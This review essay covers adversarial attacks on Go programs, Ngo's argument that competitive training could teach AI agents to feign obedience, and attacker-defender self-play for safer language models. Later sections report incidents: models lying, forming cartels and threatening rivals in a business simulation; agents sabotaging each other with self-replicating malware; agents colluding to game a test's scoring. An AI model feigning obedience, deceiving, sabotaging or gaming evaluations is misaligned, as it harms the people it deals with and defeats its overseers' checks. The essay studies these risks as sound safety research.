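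Ke Jie, who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, now says that players can beat top programs by playing dumb. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) quotes him saying he would certainly have won had he known the weakness at the time. His claim about AlphaGo is a guess, but other players have used ring attacks to beat several similar programs, including FineArt and Sai.

### Repairing the weakness

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. By May 2023, KataGo was winning all 50 test games against the original adversary with only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired networks, and it won 47 per cent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

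In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) tested this defence over a longer period, along with two others. They chose Go because it should be a favourable case. The programs are far better than people, an attacker has few legal moves, and a novice can quickly learn to avoid the ring attack.

The December 2023 version of KataGo had more than twice as much training on ring positions as the May version. A newly adapted ring adversary still won 65 per cent of games against it at 4,096 visits. Another adversary won without using a ring. In its "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and then could not recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. This attack won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits, but did less well when KataGo searched more. KataGo's developer added examples of both attacks to its training in February 2024. The researchers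 then beat the May 2024 version with a larger, oblong ring, winning 56 per cent of games at 65,536 visits.

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues set up an arms race in which they trained KataGo against the adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, for nine rounds. In each round, 18 per cent of KataGo's training games were against the latest adversary and the rest were self-play. KataGo quickly learned to beat each adversary more than 95 per cent of the time at 256 visits, and it kept its defences against the earlier ones. But the final adversary, which had used 26 per cent as much compute as the final KataGo, still won 42 per cent of games at 65,536 visits.

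They also trained a separate adversary that had played no part in the nine rounds. It won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits with less than 5 per cent of KataGo's compute, but only 4 per cent at 4,096 visits. So the training gave some protection, but KataGo failed to learn the general idea. All the adversaries from the nine rounds used rings, and the differences between those rings hardly matter to a human defender.

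Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing exploiters in Go, and its result is discouraging, but it isn't a test of AlphaStar's league. Each adversary in the nine rounds continued training from the previous one, whereas AlphaStar's main exploiters restarted each time a copy was added to the league. AlphaStar also had league exploiters and a large pool of opponents. The lack of these features may partly explain the Go adversaries' narrow repertoire.

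The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small local patches, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. An adapted adversary still won 78 per cent of games against it at 65,536 visits, so Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution does not cause the blindness to rings. They suspect self-play, since a program that plays only against itself may never explore the positions that would expose its mistakes.

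Ju, Wu and colleagues complicate that explanation in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. They trained two Go networks on a million games between strong human players, without any self-play. Using 24 of Wang and colleagues' games, they estimated the attack's chance of success at 70.44 per cent against a convolutional network and 23.91 per cent against one that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. The first figure suggests that a network can acquire the weakness without self-play, perhaps because large rings are rare in human games too. The gap between the two figures suggests that architecture matters after all. But a fixed set of games is an easy test. All three of Tseng and colleagues' defences held up well against the original adversary but failed against new ones.

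KataGo has since moved to transformers. The Go analysis service AI Sensei reports in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that this has led to fewer misreadings of complicated fights. This is an improvement in KataGo's average strength, which was already high.

For safety, the compute each side needs matters as much as the win rates. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one known attack took little compute. In their nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them. A developer who can run that search can therefore fix many weaknesses before release, which is the argument for using deliberate exploiters. But an attacker needs only one weakness that the search missed, and in these experiments could find one with a fraction of the compute the defender had used for training.

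Tseng and colleagues propose more efficient methods of finding varied attacks and training that generalises better from each one. They also suggest training against many strategies, which may find ring attacks unaided. Some newer work addresses the first proposal. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches for situations where an existing agent fails, without training an adversary, and MAESTRO, which chooses opponents and environments together because an opponent may be dangerous only in certain settings. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) applies attacker-defender training to language models.

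## Safety arguments and competing language models, 2020 to 2026

The Go experiments exposed gaps in the abilities of a program trained by self-play. Richard Ngo had raised a different worry in 2020, that competitive training might give agents the wrong motivations and that later training, instead of removing those motivations, might teach the agents to hide them.

### Motivations learned in competition

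Ngo thought it plausible that machines would reach general intelligence by competing and cooperating in a rich simulated world, much as humans did in the real one. Suppose researchers reward the agents in such a world for gathering virtual food. To get more of it than their rivals, the agents might work out the simulation's physics, invent ways to communicate and form coalitions. The researchers would care far more about these skills than about the food. But such skills are hard to recognise and reward directly, so Ngo predicted that researchers would keep rewarding something simple and rely on competition to produce the agents' most intelligent behaviour, which the reward would not specify.

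This makes it hard to penalise bad behaviour, because hoarding virtual food harms nobody. The concern is the motivation an agent acquires by doing it. Drives such as gathering resources and building coalitions help in almost any contest, and Ngo expected long training to reinforce them until they became core motivations. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already argued that an agent with almost any goal will find resources useful as a means. Ngo was explaining how agents come to have goals, and he argued that resources can become an end in themselves.

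The last step concerns fine-tuning, the short additional training that adapts a general system to a particular job. Suppose a company fine-tunes a resource-hungry agent to work as a chief executive who must not hoard anything for itself. The agent might lose its drive for resources, or it might keep the drive and conclude that the best way to satisfy it is to feign obedience until it has more power. The company would see a good chief executive in either case. Ngo thought the agent was more likely to keep the drive, because feigning obedience takes only one extra inference, whereas losing the drive means removing a goal that all the earlier training had reinforced.

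In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) made a related argument about open-ended search, which is any process meant to keep producing new things, as evolution does. They distinguish what the designer wants, what the process selects for, and what the resulting agents pursue. For example, evolution selected for survival and reproduction but produced humans who use birth control. Designers in ordinary machine learning try to keep all three close together, but in open-ended search they can only guess which pressures will lead to something valuable. Ecoffet and colleagues compare this role to an economic regulator's. Small changes in starting conditions can have effects that are very hard to predict.

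*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) adds that a constraint that works at first may stop working as the system changes, so designers have to keep revising it. OpenAI had this problem on a small scale when it walled in its hide-and-seek arena and the hiders began pushing ramps through the wall.

Ecoffet and colleagues leave open the possibility of control. People turned wolves into dogs, and breeders produced tame foxes in about 30 generations, so people can sometimes reshape what an open-ended process has made. But the cane toads released in Australia to control a pest did great ecological damage and left the pest unaffected.

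### Replies to Ngo

Ngo suspected that competition among humans had produced much of our capacity for deception and manipulation. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) similarly lists vengefulness, aggression and dishonesty among the traits that evolution plausibly favoured in humans and that competitive training could favour in machines. But one reader replied to Ngo that honesty had evolved among competitors too, so it was unclear whether a system trained only to win human approval would be more deceptive or less. Another answered that honesty evolved because groups did better when their members could make believable commitments, and that an AI system learning on its own among humans faces no such pressure. Even agents that evolved honesty together might be honest only with each other. Since human evolution produced both honesty and deception, the comparison with humans doesn't settle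 which of them AI training would favour.

Ngo's own remedy was to train for obedience during the competitive phase. Agents would receive human instructions in the simulated world, often contrary to what they already wanted, and large rewards for following them. Readers soon suggested ways agents could game this. If an automatic check measures obedience to the order "jump" by time off the ground, agents will learn to leap off cliffs. An agent might also imitate the humans and order others to bring it food, which would teach the others to distrust any instruction in an unfamiliar form. And an agent that wants resources could follow instructions only for the reward, which brings back the problem of feigned obedience. Ngo agreed that this was a concern but hoped it would help to start early, perhaps a fifth of the way through training, before other motivations had become fixed.

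None of this was based on experiments. A reviewer wrote at the time that he would find Ngo's safety proposals much more convincing with evidence that they worked on existing systems. Ngo said he did not believe all of his claims about multi-agent training as stated.

### How developers trained the leading models

Since 2020, developers have trained the leading models to predict enormous quantities of text, most of it written by people, and then used reinforcement learning on particular tasks and on ratings of the models' answers. These models did not come out of simulated contests. Ngo named GPT-3, an early model of this kind, as the existing system closest to his picture of long general training followed by light fine-tuning, though he was unsure whether it made sense to say it had motivations.

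This weakens his premise. He expected competition to dominate the longest phase of training, when core motivations form, but in these models that phase is text prediction. A model learns a great deal about deception from human writing, but pretraining doesn't reward it for deceiving anyone. The argument about feigned obedience still applies more generally, to any unwanted motivation a model acquires before fine-tuning, whatever its source.

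Competition could still enter during reinforcement learning. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (August 2026), Anderson found public evidence of only one kind of multi-agent training at the leading laboratories, in which agents learn to assist a coordinating agent. This training is cooperative, but he expects more complex kinds to follow. He also describes an early warning from Vending Bench Arena, a test in which agents run competing simulated businesses. After Anthropic had trained its model Claude on business tasks and on resisting hostile agents, Claude often lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals in the test. Anthropic left this training out of Claude Opus 4.8, and the behaviour disappeared.

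The cartels resemble the coalition-building that Ngo had in mind, and they came from a late stage of training. But the example doesn't show that such traits are hard to remove, because Anthropic trained a new model without them, whereas Ngo's argument is about removing them from a model that already has them.

### Attackers and defenders in one game

Ngo also claimed that multi-agent training makes new safety techniques possible. Developers usually make language models safer by collecting prompts that get past a model's safeguards, training the model to resist them, and waiting for someone to find new ones. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) turned this cycle into a single game called Self-RedTeam.

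One model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker receives a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it, either to disguise the harmful one or to make the harmless one look suspicious. The defender sees only the rewritten prompt and answers it. A separate judge model labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. The defender earns reward for harmless answers and for refusing only when it should, and the attacker receives the opposite reward. Without the harmless requests, the defender could win by refusing everything. Both roles also earn a small reward for writing private reasoning in the required format, and the attacker earns another for keeping the original request's intent.

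Liu and colleagues prove a theorem about the idealised game. Let r(x, y) be the judge's score for answer y to prompt x, with −1 for an unsafe answer and between 0 and 1 for a safe one. The attacker chooses a strategy A and the defender a strategy D, with the objective

min over A, max over D, of the average of r(x, y).

By the theorem, if a plain refusal scores zero, then r(x, y) ≥ 0 for every prompt x at a Nash equilibrium, so every answer is safe. If some prompt got an unsafe answer, the attacker could send that prompt every time and force the average score down to −1, so at equilibrium the average must already be that low. But then the defender could do better by refusing everything, so this cannot be an equilibrium.

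Liu and colleagues point out that the theorem does not guarantee that training will reach an equilibrium. There are two further gaps. First, language models' answers are partly random, so a defender might answer a prompt unsafely one time in ten and still have a positive average score on it. If the attacker gains nothing by sending that prompt, the defender has no incentive to improve. Second, the real training penalises refusals of harmless prompts. Liu and colleagues treat this as a restriction on which defenders are allowed and say that the theorem still applies. But the proof relies on a defender that refuses everything, which the restriction rules out. The proof would instead need a defender that refuses only harmful prompts and answers the rest safely. It is reasonable to assume that such a defender is possible, but that assumption is stronger than the theorem's.

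The experiments used five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The largest, Qwen2.5-14B, originally complied with 74.2 per cent of the disguised harmful prompts in one standard test. Training only the defender, against a fixed set of attacks, reduced this to 50.5 per cent, and self-play reduced it to 37.2 per cent. Both versions also trained on ordinary conversation. Without that training, self-play reduced the rate to 27.2 per cent but made the model much worse at conversation. The defender-only model resisted almost all the attacks it had trained on, so its weakness was in generalising to others.

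An attacker trained alone against a fixed defender found a tactic that worked and kept using it, for 86.3 per cent of its attacks. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30 per cent. The Go adversaries trained against KataGo also relied on a narrow range of tactics, although KataGo, unlike the fixed defender, changed between rounds.

A changing opponent does not fully explain this variety, because self-play without private reasoning produced the least varied attacks of all. That version still made Qwen2.5-14B's defence nearly as strong as the full method did (30.8 per cent compared with 27.2 per cent, both without conversation practice). The defender may therefore benefit less from varied attacks than from an attacker that responds to it.

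The tests most like the Go experiments let an attacker attack the model after its training had finished. In one, a system that plans attacks over several turns of conversation still succeeded 66 per cent of the time against the trained Qwen2.5-14B, down from 76 per cent before training.

### Separate players

In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) argue that one model cannot easily learn both to attack and to defend, because each update for the attacker may undo some of what the defender has learned. They train two models in turn, freezing one while the other learns. An ordinary safety-trained model often refuses to act as an attacker, so they first train the attacker on examples of rewritten prompts. DeepMind had similarly begun AlphaStar's training with human games.

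Wen and colleagues also use a stricter equilibrium, in which the defender must give a best response to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. At this equilibrium, if every prompt has a safe fallback answer that scores at least zero, every answer the defender might give also scores at least zero. This closes the gap left by random answers, but the theorem still doesn't guarantee that training will reach this equilibrium.

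On the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, MAGIC reduced the success rate of disguised harmful prompts from 70.1 to 19.8 per cent. Training the defender against a frozen attacker reduced it further, to 12.7 per cent, but that defender answered only 81.2 per cent of the harmless prompts in one test, against 94.5 per cent for the full system, and was worse at following instructions. On this evidence, a learning attacker mainly helps the defender to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

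Wen and colleagues tested attackers and defenders from different stages of training against each other. The attacker improved at first, the defender caught up, and further progress then became harder and harder for the attacker. They interpret this as the game approaching equilibrium. The slowdown might instead be a pause, like the long one in hide-and-seek before box surfing appeared.

### Safe according to whom?

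In both systems, an answer counts as safe if the judge rates it safe. If the judge fails to recognise some kind of harm, a defender can give harmful answers of that kind at equilibrium without contradicting either theorem. A defender can also learn to write answers that the judge accepts but a careful person would reject, which would be specification gaming.

Liu and colleagues offer evidence that this did not explain their results. Self-RedTeam's usual judge is WildGuard, a model built to detect harmful content. When they trained with Qwen3Guard instead and tested with WildGuard, most safety scores improved slightly. They also found improvements on tests scored by GPT-4o and on tests with fixed labels.

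MAGIC uses Qwen3Guard to give rewards in training and as its main judge in testing, but Wen and colleagues also ran some tests with GPT-4o. The table gives the percentage of plain harmful requests from the standard HarmBench collection that succeeded against three versions of Qwen2.5-7B.

| Defender | Judged by Qwen3Guard | Judged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25.0 | 25.6 |
| Self-RedTeam | 4.7 | 19.4 |
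| MAGIC | 1.9 | 13.4 |

The judges' scores are similar for the original model but differ on how much the training helped. Since MAGIC trained on Qwen3Guard's verdicts, its defender may have learned to pass that judge in particular. But Self-RedTeam has a similar gap despite training with WildGuard. The two guard models may share blind spots, or the tests may have differed otherwise. The improvement is probably real, but its measured size depends heavily on the judge.

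### Escalation with and without learning rivals

In Self-RedTeam and MAGIC, both sides learn and each changes the problem the other faces, so they are full autocurricula. Other research on competing language models often lacks this mutual adaptation. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes that competitive pressures can exist even where adaptation is impossible, and distinguishes them from selection pressures, which favour some traits over others.

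*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write programs for Core War, a 1984 game in which programs share one simulated memory and try to make each other crash. In each round, the language model repeatedly modified programs, and the experiment kept the best ones, until it had a new champion for the contest against all the earlier champions. The old champions and the language model never changed, so each new champion adapted to its predecessors, and only later programs adapted to it. This is closer to fictitious play than to two rivals learning together.

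Programs evolved against a single human-written opponent were narrow specialists, rather like AlphaStar's exploiters. Together they beat or tied 96.3 per cent of 294 human-written programs, but the average one beat or tied only 27.9 per cent. Programs evolved over successive rounds against past champions became better against human-written opponents they had not faced in training. Training against the full history of champions produced 77 per cent fewer strategic cycles than training against only the latest one.

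The 96 separate runs became more alike in how their programs performed against different opponents, though not in how the code was written. Ecoffet and colleagues had proposed comparing independent runs to see how predictable open-ended search is, and this result suggests that its broad direction may be easier to predict than its details. The convergence was weak and visible only across many runs. Change also slowed within each run, but Kumar and colleagues had partly expected that, because each new champion makes up a smaller share of the opposition. The experiment offers little evidence about harmful motivations, since the game's objective is to destroy other programs.

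El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, measured a harm. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Each model wrote two versions of a message, and an audience of 20 people simulated by GPT-4o mini chose between them. The model then trained on the version the audience preferred. In one variant, it also learned to predict the audience's comments. There was no arms race, because the competitors were two outputs of the same model and the audience did not learn.

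El and Zou report a 188.6 per cent increase in disinformation on social media, a figure that is large because the starting rate was so low. The table gives the share of messages that GPT-4o flagged before and after training with the audience's comments.

| Flagged content | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Disinformation in election messages | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
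| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Five of the six rates rose even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which became more accurate. When El and Zou described audience members by age, income and similar facts instead of by short biographies, misrepresentation in sales still rose, but election disinformation did not change on average. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but won only about half a percentage point more often.

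The experiment supports the first step of Ngo's argument on a small scale, because the models made things up even though nobody rewarded them for it. It also shows that this can happen without a rival that learns. It does not test whether the models acquired lasting motivations.

Rival agents can also escalate without training. Anderson describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave several Claude agents conflicting instructions for the same codebase, such as converting it to different programming languages. The agents tried to shut each other down, and some used self-replicating malware for sabotage. They responded to each other's moves within the task, but the experiment did not train them on the outcome.

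In July 2026, many OpenAI agents coordinated for days to trick the scoring system of a security test they were supposed to work on separately, according to an investigation by METR and Redwood Research (summarised in Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The incident is not evidence of an arms race between learners, because the agents were pursuing a score together rather than learning to beat one another.
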